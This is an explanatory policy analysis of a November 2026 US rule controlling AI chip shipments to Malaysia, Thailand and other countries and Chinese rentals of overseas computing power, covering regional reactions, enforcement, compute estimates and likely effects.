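Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data center operators should comply with the rule. In AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), he argued that it will give investors "clear direction". He also said Malaysia would ask the US to clarify how licensing works and what the rule means for data centers that provide services to third parties. Operators whose tenants rent computing power on to others need the second clarification to know how far down the chain of customers they have to check. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a similar call for guidance and support for companies.

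Malaysia itself requires a permit to export American AI chips. But importers need no license to bring the chips in, and data centers do not have to tell the government who their end users are, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. A customs officer who finds AI servers at the airport can ask for the export permit, but the government has no list of the chips that should be in Malaysia's data centers, so it may not notice when some disappear.

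Johari told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia could not properly enforce the American controls without records of who was buying the chips, and he asked the US for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

BIS can probably fulfill only part of that request. It will learn about new shipments from license applications and the monthly reports on chips for American companies. Most of the chips already in Malaysia arrived without a license, so Nvidia and the server manufacturers probably have better records of them than BIS does. BIS would also have to decide whether to share information that companies usually give it in confidence.

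The Malaysian government's account of possible smuggling changed during November. On November 10, Johari said Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it. Three days later, his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had reexported chips. By November 18, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix. Johari still said he had received no evidence of data center tenants illegally reexporting chips, and that the US should produce shipping documents if it had them. His deputy then announced a wider review of chip shipments (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

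Malaysia acted faster once the US had put Megaspeed on the Entity List. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported on November 24 that the government was preparing an advisory. According to Mustaffa, the trade ministry told its investment agency to notify operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to the seven listed companies. This goes further than the US listing, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology, so a landlord that only leases a building to Speedmatrix would not usually need a US license.

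Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia had raised its concerns with President Trump in Manila, and with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would accept a condition allowing American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, but would not accept any condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets.

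The November 2026 rule's known requirements concern shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia and the use of data centers, and don't include the condition Anwar described. He may have been talking about wider trade negotiations, since he mentioned existing agreements and Greer handles trade policy. His remarks therefore don't show that Malaysia has accepted or rejected the rule. They do explain his reluctance to confront Washington, since he cited a $15 billion Google project and said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

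### Thailand

Thailand's government was less worried, at least at first. Narit Therdsteerasukdi, who heads the Board of Investment, said on November 18 that the rule was unlikely to harm the projects his agency had approved. In Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026), he points out that Thailand's main competitors in the region face the same rule and that its biggest digital investors are American, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. He also said extra reporting could make Thailand's industry more credible. Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) reports a similar but conditional forecast from the central bank.

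Thai officials also offered reassurance that the country imports few chips from the United States. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) gives the share as 0.7% in a headline. That share is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and the US requires licenses for those too.

Researchers at the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI), a think tank, are less optimistic. They looked at 42 data center projects worth about 750 billion baht ($22 billion) that the Board of Investment approved between 2024 and 2026, and sorted them by ownership. Bangkokbiznews' *'TDRI' ชี้สหรัฐยกระดับคุมส่งออกชิป* (2026) gives their results:

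| Owners | Projects | Investment | Share of total | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese parent company | At least 2 | 95 billion baht | 12.7% | The US will probably refuse licenses, so projects may shrink, avoid advanced chips or end |
| Thai companies and partners | 17 | 322 billion baht | 42.9% | Licenses for every shipment and more checks on customers |
| American parent company | Not given | Not given | Not given | No license, only monthly reports |

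American companies account for at most about 333 billion baht, or 44%. This figure assumes that they own all the remaining projects, some of which may belong to owners from other countries.

The 12.7% figure for the Chinese share is probably too low. TDRI notes that more detailed Board of Investment data show ten projects with Chinese parents instead of two. The total also seems to leave out ByteDance's 842 billion baht project, which is larger than all 42 projects combined. Adding it would raise the Chinese share to about 59%. But the new rule does not put that whole amount at risk, because ByteDance already needed a license for its own advanced chips.

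TDRI also warns that if Thailand's data centers stand half empty, they will still tie up large amounts of electricity and water while employing few people. It adds that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths and other raw materials. The researchers don't think Thailand can solve the problem soon by building its own AI chip factories, because those would depend on machines and software from the US and its allies. They recommend "Small AI", which relies less on expensive hardware.

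### China and the Shenzhen meeting

China warned the United States of retaliation over the new restrictions, according to a Straits Times report that Tham cites.

The rule took effect on November 19, the day President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Four days later, the US added Megaspeed and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex to the Entity List. Any discussion between the two presidents of a softer chip policy had not changed either measure by early December.

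Trump's view of the rule is unclear. Reuters reported on November 16 that he said one side in the dispute between his Commerce and Treasury secretaries wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted "a blowup". He called both views acceptable, and either could prevail when BIS decides on licenses for Chinese customers.

### Nvidia and the American cloud companies

Nvidia declined to comment on the rule. According to TDRI, the company temporarily stopped shipping servers to the region while it adapted its procedures. This is plausible, since Nvidia's suppliers and partners had only three days to prepare and could not lawfully ship to most local customers without a license. But TDRI's statement is the only evidence for a general pause, and shipments of chips for American-owned data centers did not need to stop.

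Nvidia already limited its partners' Chinese business before the rule. It requires its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer, Teoh reports. Because this limit is a percentage, it allows a large operator to do much more Chinese business than the US rule allows without a license. For example, a partner with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit. Those chips total about 78 million TPP, more than six times the amount at which the remote-access control requires a license.

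Amazon, Microsoft and Google are likely to gain customers. A technology industry source told The Nation Thailand that companies wanting reliable access to the newest chips might turn to American clouds, and that Chinese cloud providers might turn to Chinese-made chips. Thai operators would have to pay for staff and systems to check who owns their customers, and might have to turn some away. Cloud services and rented server space that do not involve advanced AI chips should continue as before.

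Waiting for a license can cost a local operator more than applying for one. Suppose a Malaysian company buys 3,000 H100s and expects to rent them out for $2 an hour each. If the license takes 90 days, the company loses about $13 million in revenue, assuming the chips would have been rented the whole time. An American competitor can install the same chips without waiting and offer them to the same customers.

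Other chip companies, server manufacturers and trade associations can submit public comments until January 19, 2027. They have reason to ask for faster reviews, since suppliers lose revenue when sales to local operators fall through. American cloud companies have less reason to object to the five-country license requirement, though the remote-access control can affect them too.

### Share prices and financing

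Investors began selling before BIS issued the rule. YTL Power, which owns the data center business of the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, lost an eighth of its market value, or RM5.5 billion (about $1.3 billion), in the week of November 10. Investors were mainly concerned about Megaspeed. According to Tan, The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL data center in Johor. An analyst told Teoh that if Megaspeed used a large part of YTL's capacity, investors would have to ask whether YTL could enforce the contracts and find other customers.

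The losses spread on November 17, the first trading day after the release. MN Holdings fell by as much as 19.35% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). MN Holdings lays power cables and builds substations, so investors seem to have expected fewer new data centers, not just lower profits at existing ones. An intraday low is only a rough guide because a share can recover by the close.

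Banks had also become cautious. Teoh reported on November 13 that, according to banking executives, about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. The executives expected delays of up to six months while they waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply, but that an operator without chips had nothing to sell. The banker added that no lender would deal with a company under US investigation.

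The rule has given lenders some of the clarity they wanted by specifying which shipments need a license, but they still can't tell how many applications BIS will approve or how long approval will take. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that funders were still in the market but had become more selective, and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia might never be built.

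The size of the Chinese business at risk is uncertain. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market, according to Teoh. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the "China-linked" share of Southeast Asia's capacity at 32% to 63%. The range is wide partly because a data center can have a Chinese owner, a Chinese tenant or both. All these figures overstate what the rule affects, because they include ordinary computing, recommender systems and customers below the threshold.

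Malaysia's data center investment may have been slowing before the rule. The government approved RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and RM123.5 billion in the first nine months. That leaves about RM28 billion for the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion for the first two. The two totals may not cover the same projects, though, and approvals vary a lot from quarter to quarter. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns. A fall in investment in 2027 would therefore not be due to the rule alone.

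### Does the rule treat partner countries unfairly?

The main complaint in the region is that the rule burdens companies that have done nothing wrong. Garekar says it creates a two-tier market in Singapore, where only non-American operators, including local ones, need licenses. TDRI warns that the rule, a security measure, could become a trade barrier and leave a few large American companies in control of Thailand's computing market. The same concern applies to local operators in Indonesia and Brazil.

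The US argues that the rule allows legitimate business to continue. BIS can approve a license for an honest Malaysian operator, and the exclusion for American companies keeps much of the region's investment out of the licensing system. BIS also exempts recommender systems from the remote-access control and lets data centers serve Chinese customers up to the threshold. Johari and Narit partly agree, since both have said that clearer rules or more reporting could help their countries attract investors.

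The exclusion protects the host countries better than it protects their companies. If Google, rather than a Malaysian company, builds a data center in Johor, Malaysia still gets the construction work and sells the electricity, but the profits from renting out the chips go to Google. How much local companies are disadvantaged depends on how quickly BIS approves their licenses. If approval usually takes weeks, the disadvantage will be mostly paperwork, but if it takes months, customers who need chips soon will choose an American provider even if BIS eventually approves every application.

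BIS has a reasonable security argument for treating American companies differently, because it can inspect and punish them more easily at home. That argument is weaker for Japanese or Dutch cloud companies, whose governments work closely with Washington on chip controls. The rule could also harm American interests in Southeast Asia. Garekar points to a tension between the rule and Washington's broader technology diplomacy in the region. Governments that can't rely on American chips also have more reason to consider Chinese ones. Wen (2026) writes in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that part of the region's appeal was its willingness to do business with both sides.

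### Congress

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule on the day of its release. In a committee statement, he called it "an important step" that would help protect America's lead in AI. He also said the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China. US policy is less strict than that suggests, since the administration has allowed some H200 sales to China and BIS can license rentals of even newer chips.

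The House's lopsided vote for the Remote Access Security Act in January suggests that members of both parties support licensing rentals in principle.

Many lawmakers want to go further on chip sales than the November 2026 rule, which leaves decisions about sales to China to the administration. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily remove the administration's power to decide on sales of Blackwell-class chips. The bill alone would not make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the same chips in Malaysia.

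## Can the rule be enforced, and will it limit China's access to computing power?

BIS can probably enforce the rule against large companies that will continue to need American chips, but it will have much more trouble with smugglers and small resellers. Chinese companies get between a fifth and a little over a third of their AI computing power from chips rented abroad. Losing those rentals would hurt them, but would probably delay their models by months rather than years.

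### BIS's staff, budget and fines

BIS has between 500 and 600 employees, who control exports of goods ranging from machine tools to satellites. Congress raised its budget from $191 million in fiscal year 2025 to about $235 million in fiscal year 2026. Megaspeed reportedly bought Nvidia products worth about 20 times that budget.

BIS posts export control officers at American embassies and consulates to check on foreign buyers. In 2025 it had about a dozen worldwide, and one officer in Singapore covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers. The officer needs local cooperation to enter them, and diverting chips may not be a crime in the host country. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025 and Opens Internal Probe* (2026) notes that Singapore does not prohibit companies from transferring advanced AI chips abroad. Its police therefore need another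 offense to investigate, such as lying to a supplier.

BIS also started with limited knowledge of the rental market. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rent Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

License applications will add to BIS's work. The agency handled about 38,000 applications in fiscal year 2023, took 38 days on average and refused 2%. In August 2025, Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck because of turmoil at the agency, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. It is unclear how far BIS has caught up. Suppliers have to wait for their licenses before shipping chips, so delays mostly hurt honest operators. But a backlog also puts pressure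 on officials to approve applications without looking closely at the customers.

BIS can fine violators about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking machines, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to China's largest chip manufacturer, roughly twice what the shipments were worth. Cadence, which sells chip design software, agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

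Both are American companies with assets that the government can reach. A broker in Kuala Lumpur with a rented office has less to lose. Even the maximum fine, twice the value of the goods, deters smugglers only if BIS catches enough of them. If it caught a quarter of them and always collected the maximum, the average fine per smuggler would be half the value of the goods (0.25 × 2). A trader who could resell servers in China at a markup of more than 50% would still profit on average. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people the US can arrest.

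Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave neither country-by-country evidence of diversion nor a way to measure whether enforcement is working. Outsiders can roughly test the five-country license requirement by comparing the servers China records as arriving from Malaysia with those Malaysia records as leaving. If the requirement reduces smuggling through Malaysia, the gap should shrink.

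### What a seller can find out about its customers

A supplier or data center can learn a fair amount from public records about who owns and runs a company. In Singapore, anyone can pay a few dollars for an extract that names a company's directors and shareholders. But only the authorities can see the country's register of the people who ultimately control companies, and places such as the British Virgin Islands usually keep shareholders' names private.

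Suppose a Singapore company orders 2,000 chips, and its only shareholder is a company in the British Virgin Islands. The supplier asks who owns that company and receives a certificate naming a Singaporean businesswoman. If she holds the shares for a company in Hangzhou under a private agreement, no register will show it. The Hangzhou company gets the chips, and the supplier has probably not broken the rule, because it asked sensible questions and had no "knowledge" of the Chinese owner.

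Payments are often harder to hide than ownership. Megaspeed's records, for example, show deposits from Alibaba's subsidiary that roughly matched the full price of the hardware. A supplier may learn more by asking who is paying for the servers, and what the payer gets in return, than by asking only for a list of shareholders.

Some companies can avoid the control openly by moving their headquarters. The test depends on where a developer is headquartered, so one that really moves out of China and has no Chinese parent no longer counts as Chinese. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. BIS would have to decide how much of a business must move for the new headquarters to count.

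Finding out who is using rented chips is even harder. An operator knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has reserved and which network addresses it connects from, but an engineer in Beijing can connect through a server in Singapore. If the customer is a reseller, the operator may see only the reseller. If that reseller rents to a second reseller, the operator has no contract with the second one and can't demand its customer list.

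The US government has the same problem with American companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would say, when asked, what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities, but it never finished the rule. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, has called for stronger checks on renters' identity and ownership. The November 2026 rule requires "robust due diligence" but leaves each company to work out how to do it.

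### Checking where the chips are

For smuggling, a technical check could do some of the work of inspectors. Location verification uses the time that a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip that should be in Johor. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so an answer that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 500 kilometers away:

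**maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2**

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Smugglers can delay the signal, but they can't make it travel faster than light. They also can't easily pass off another machine as the chip, as long as nobody can copy its key. In physical inspections, by contrast, smugglers have shown visitors other servers with copied serial numbers.

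A slow response is weaker evidence than a fast one, because a network fault can also cause a delay. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, broken or in storage. The method would therefore give BIS a list of chips to look for, which would be useful because the agency has only one officer in the region.

Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking and insists that its chips contain no "kill switches" or hidden access, partly because of China, whose internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. But in December 2025 Nvidia said it was developing optional software that would let data center operators monitor their chips, including their location. Bot Mutiny, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had told him privately that it could implement location rules, while an industry group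 called them potentially infeasible. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Given the company's work on optional software, the dispute is probably more about whether the government should require tracking than whether tracking is possible.

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to make location verification a condition for exporting advanced chips. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reviews the bill among several intended to close gaps in the controls. It was not law in early December 2026, but it is probably one of the three bills that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman agreed to attach to the annual defense bill. Even without the bill, BIS can make location checks a condition of a license in the five countries.

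Location verification would not help enforce the remote-access control, because it does not show who is using a chip. A chip in Johor that Alibaba rents would pass the check, since it is where it is supposed to be.

### Where China's computing power comes from

The possible effect of the rule depends on how much computing power Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk tried to count every source in 2026, after the Supermicro indictment in March. The figures are in H100-equivalents:

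| Source | Central estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk separately calculated the computing power that China's AI developers would need for their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors did not share their numbers until they had finished, so the agreement gives some support to the total, though not to how it divides between the sources. The second author concedes that both estimates may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

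The figure for rented chips is the least certain. It comes from a simulation that combines reports about known sites with a guess at how many remain undiscovered. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance. BIS can supervise Oracle much more easily than an unknown reseller. The five-country license requirement doesn't apply to chips for Oracle, but the remote-access control does.

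ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. This is unconvincing, because during training the chips exchange data mainly with each other, inside the data center. The developer only has to bring in the training data and take out the trained model, which Chinese engineers have already done with hard drives. China's own restrictions on sending users' data abroad may be a greater obstacle.

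The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, published a higher total in October 2026. According to ServerNews, the institute put China's computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million (22%) came from remote access. Its forecast for 2027, which predates the rule, was 8.8 million in total and 2.8 million from remote access. Remote access would therefore supply 1.8 million of the 4.2 million added, or 43%.

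Epoch AI attributes more to smuggling, with a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Chinese companies therefore still depend heavily on American chips, but increasingly on rented or smuggled ones.

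### What Chinese companies have done

Some Chinese companies tried to secure Nvidia capacity overseas before the rule was issued. Three people told Reuters, in a November 12 report carried by AsiaOne, that a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so internally and that other companies had contacted data centers about reservations. Smaller AI developers were considering the same. They mainly feared that the scandal at Nvidia would help the Remote Access Security Act pass the Senate. They seem to have expected restrictions from Congress, which is slow, but BIS acted within four days.

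The rush probably achieved little, because only services that were already running when the rule took effect have until February 17 to get a license.

Two of the sources also said traders in China had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips because buyers expected a crackdown on smuggling. Procurement records show that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist.

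A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips abroad has more reason to buy smuggled ones at home. If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips and replaced just a quarter of them with smuggled ones, smugglers would have to supply about 256,000 more H100-equivalents, over half of ChinaTalk's estimate of the total smuggled so far. The remote-access control will therefore work better if the five-country license requirement also works.

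There is little public evidence of what Chinese companies have done since November 16. Rental contracts are private, and existing customers do not have to change anything until the February deadline. New contracts between Chinese companies and data centers in the United States would be one early sign that the companies are adapting.

### Could the business move to other countries?

The rule's remote-access control applies worldwide, so it covers rentals even if companies move to a country that isn't on the list, as critics of country lists argue they will. If a Chinese company gives up 5,000 chips in Johor and rents 5,000 in Manila or Osaka, the operator still needs a license.

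But BIS would be less likely to find out about a hidden Chinese customer in the Philippines or Japan than in Malaysia. A Malaysian operator now has to apply for every delivery, so an official will see its name and can ask about its customers. In the Philippines or Japan, a supplier applies only if it knows about the Chinese customer. An operator that hides the customer is breaking the law in all three countries, but in Malaysia it has to deceive BIS as well as its supplier. The Commerce Secretary can add the Philippines to the list, though only after someone notices the problem there.

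Smugglers can also shift their operations elsewhere. Southeast Asia was convenient partly because most shipments there needed no license. Brokers could instead go through India or Taiwan, or buy the servers inside the United States, which SemiAnalysis already considers the largest source of reexported chips. The five-country requirement would make smuggling slower and more expensive but would not end it.

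Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in data centers in the United States, which the control does not cover. This would bring the business within reach of American courts and inspectors, but it would not reduce the computing power available to China unless American companies refused Chinese customers or Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

### Could customers split their rentals?

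A Chinese company can legally stay under the threshold by renting chips in several data centers that are not linked. It could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators, or 7,000 in all, and nobody would need a license under the remote-access control.

How useful those chips would be depends on what they are used for. Answering users' questions is easy to split between sites, because each question needs only one copy of the model, and a copy can usually run on a few dozen chips at most. Small experiments are just as easy to split. A single large training run is hard to split, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between cities are far slower than those inside a building. Researchers have developed training methods that need much less communication, but the leading developers still build very large clusters.

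Splitting also becomes unmanageable at the scale on which Chinese companies now rent. With no more than 757 H100-equivalents per site, ChinaTalk's total of 1,026,000 would require about 1,355 data centers. Blackwell chips would require about twice as many, because their speed with 4-bit numbers counts toward the threshold. If BIS counts each customer separately, several Chinese companies could share a building, which would reduce the number of sites. Even so, splitting mostly lets small companies carry on and large ones keep part of the computing power they have.

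Resellers and hidden owners are a bigger threat to the control because a company that conceals its identity can rent as many chips as it likes in one place.

### Would the rule push buyers to Huawei?

Jensen Huang and others have long argued that export controls help Huawei by giving it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. The usual reply is that Huawei can't make enough chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, and says this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, under production assumptions it calls very aggressive.

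These percentages understate how useful Huawei is to China, because Nvidia supplies the whole world and Huawei mainly has to supply China. Whether Huawei could replace the rented chips is more relevant. By ChinaTalk's count, China had acquired about 700,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's main AI chips since early 2024, less than Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips already have owners, so if ByteDance wants more of them, it has to outbid another Chinese company or wait for Huawei to expand production.

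Huawei may expand quickly. Under an aggressive assumption by the Council on Foreign Relations, it will make 2 million AI chips in 2026. If each matched Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has about 0.77 times the computing power of an H100, together they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, enough to replace all the rented chips. Actual output is probably much lower, because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory and its manufacturer, which can't buy the best machines, has to use an older production process. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, yet it has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

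Over the next year or two, the rule can't increase Huawei's sales much, because its factories already can't meet demand. The longer term is less certain. Developers who have to use Huawei's chips will improve the software for them, and software is one of Nvidia's main advantages. Steady orders also make it easier to finance new factories. But Beijing was pursuing self-reliance long before this rule, so Huawei would have had much of that support anyway. The dispute is also about what American companies lose. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), a discussion from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), considers the implications for both industry and competition with China.

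### Why restrict rentals while selling H200s?

*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, May 2026) argued that if the US kept restricting China's access to the best AI, it would eventually have to restrict cloud computing as well. But the administration had already loosened the restriction on chips themselves.

On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the H200 and similar or weaker chips (Federal Register, 2026). A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, while Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed them.

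The exporter has to certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and that shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the country. The application must also list remote users from China and several other countries. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that President Trump proclaimed a 25% import tariff on these chips on January 14. Because chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, the tariff works as an export fee.

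Together with the November 2026 rule, this means that BIS treats the same chip quite differently depending on where it is and who owns it:

| What happens to the H200s | How BIS treats it |
|---|---|
| An exporter sends them from the US to a company in China | Case-by-case review, with the conditions above |
| A supplier sends them to China from a third country | Presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary installs them in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
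| A Japanese operator buys them and rents 800 to a Chinese company | Case-by-case review |
| A Japanese operator buys them and rents 700 to a Chinese company | No license, if it has no other such customers |

The order is hard to defend on security grounds. If the aim were only to keep some control over what China does with H200s, renting them out would be safer than selling them. A Japanese company that rents out a chip in Osaka keeps control of it and can end the contract if Washington objects, whereas a chip that Nvidia has sold to a company in China is there for good, and American inspectors are unlikely to see it again.

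The administration can reply that it has let China buy few chips and is restricting its access to many more. Grunewald estimates that 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under license, equal to about 4% of ChinaTalk's figure for rented computing power. Data centers abroad also offer Blackwell chips, which BIS's January policy does not allow China to buy. On this view, the US lets China have a limited number of older chips, collects a quarter of the price and keeps the newest chips for others. That explains most of the policy, but not why H200s still count in full toward the rental limit even though China can buy them.

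The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that selling H200s to China makes enforcement harder. Before 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data center was almost certainly contraband. Now an investigator first has to find out whether it came in under a license.

### How large could the effect be?

If Chinese companies lost all the computing power they rent abroad, their total would fall by 36%, according to ChinaTalk's figures. They won't lose all of it, because recommender systems are exempt, small customers can stay under the threshold, some of the chips are in the United States, and BIS will presumably approve some licenses. If they kept half of the rented computing power, their total would fall by 18%.

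Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power behind the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that loses 36% of its computing power would reach any given size of training run roughly three to four months late, and one that loses 18% would be less than two months late. This assumes that the developer cuts all its uses of computing power by the same proportion. It could instead protect its most important training run and give users a slower service.

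The gap between Chinese and American models does not closely match the gap in computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, yet the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind, ServerNews reports. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that the gap could grow to as much as nine months because of a crackdown on distillation as well as export controls.

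The rule could limit the growth of Chinese companies' computing power more than it reduces what they already have. BIS is in its strongest position, both legally and practically, when a data center needs new chips. The Institute for Progress expected China to add 1.8 million H100-equivalents of rented computing power by the end of 2027, and most of that would have to come from deliveries of new chips.

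Rhodium Group modeled what would happen if the US strictly enforced the limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and ended the H200 licenses. In that case, the American lead in computing power would widen from 6 times China's total to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 it could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself. If the administration instead let Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies, the lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, because Trump is worried about Chinese retaliation and takes advice from supporters of both approaches.

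Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that the rule would affect China much more than adding one company to the Entity List, and the numbers support her view. Megaspeed's estimated 140,000 chips would amount to only about a seventh of the computing power that China rents if each were equal to an H100, and perhaps a fifth or a quarter if the newer chips are counted at their full speed. The Entity List does have one advantage, because BIS starts from a presumption of denial for companies on it, while under the rule BIS can still approve every Chinese customer that applies.
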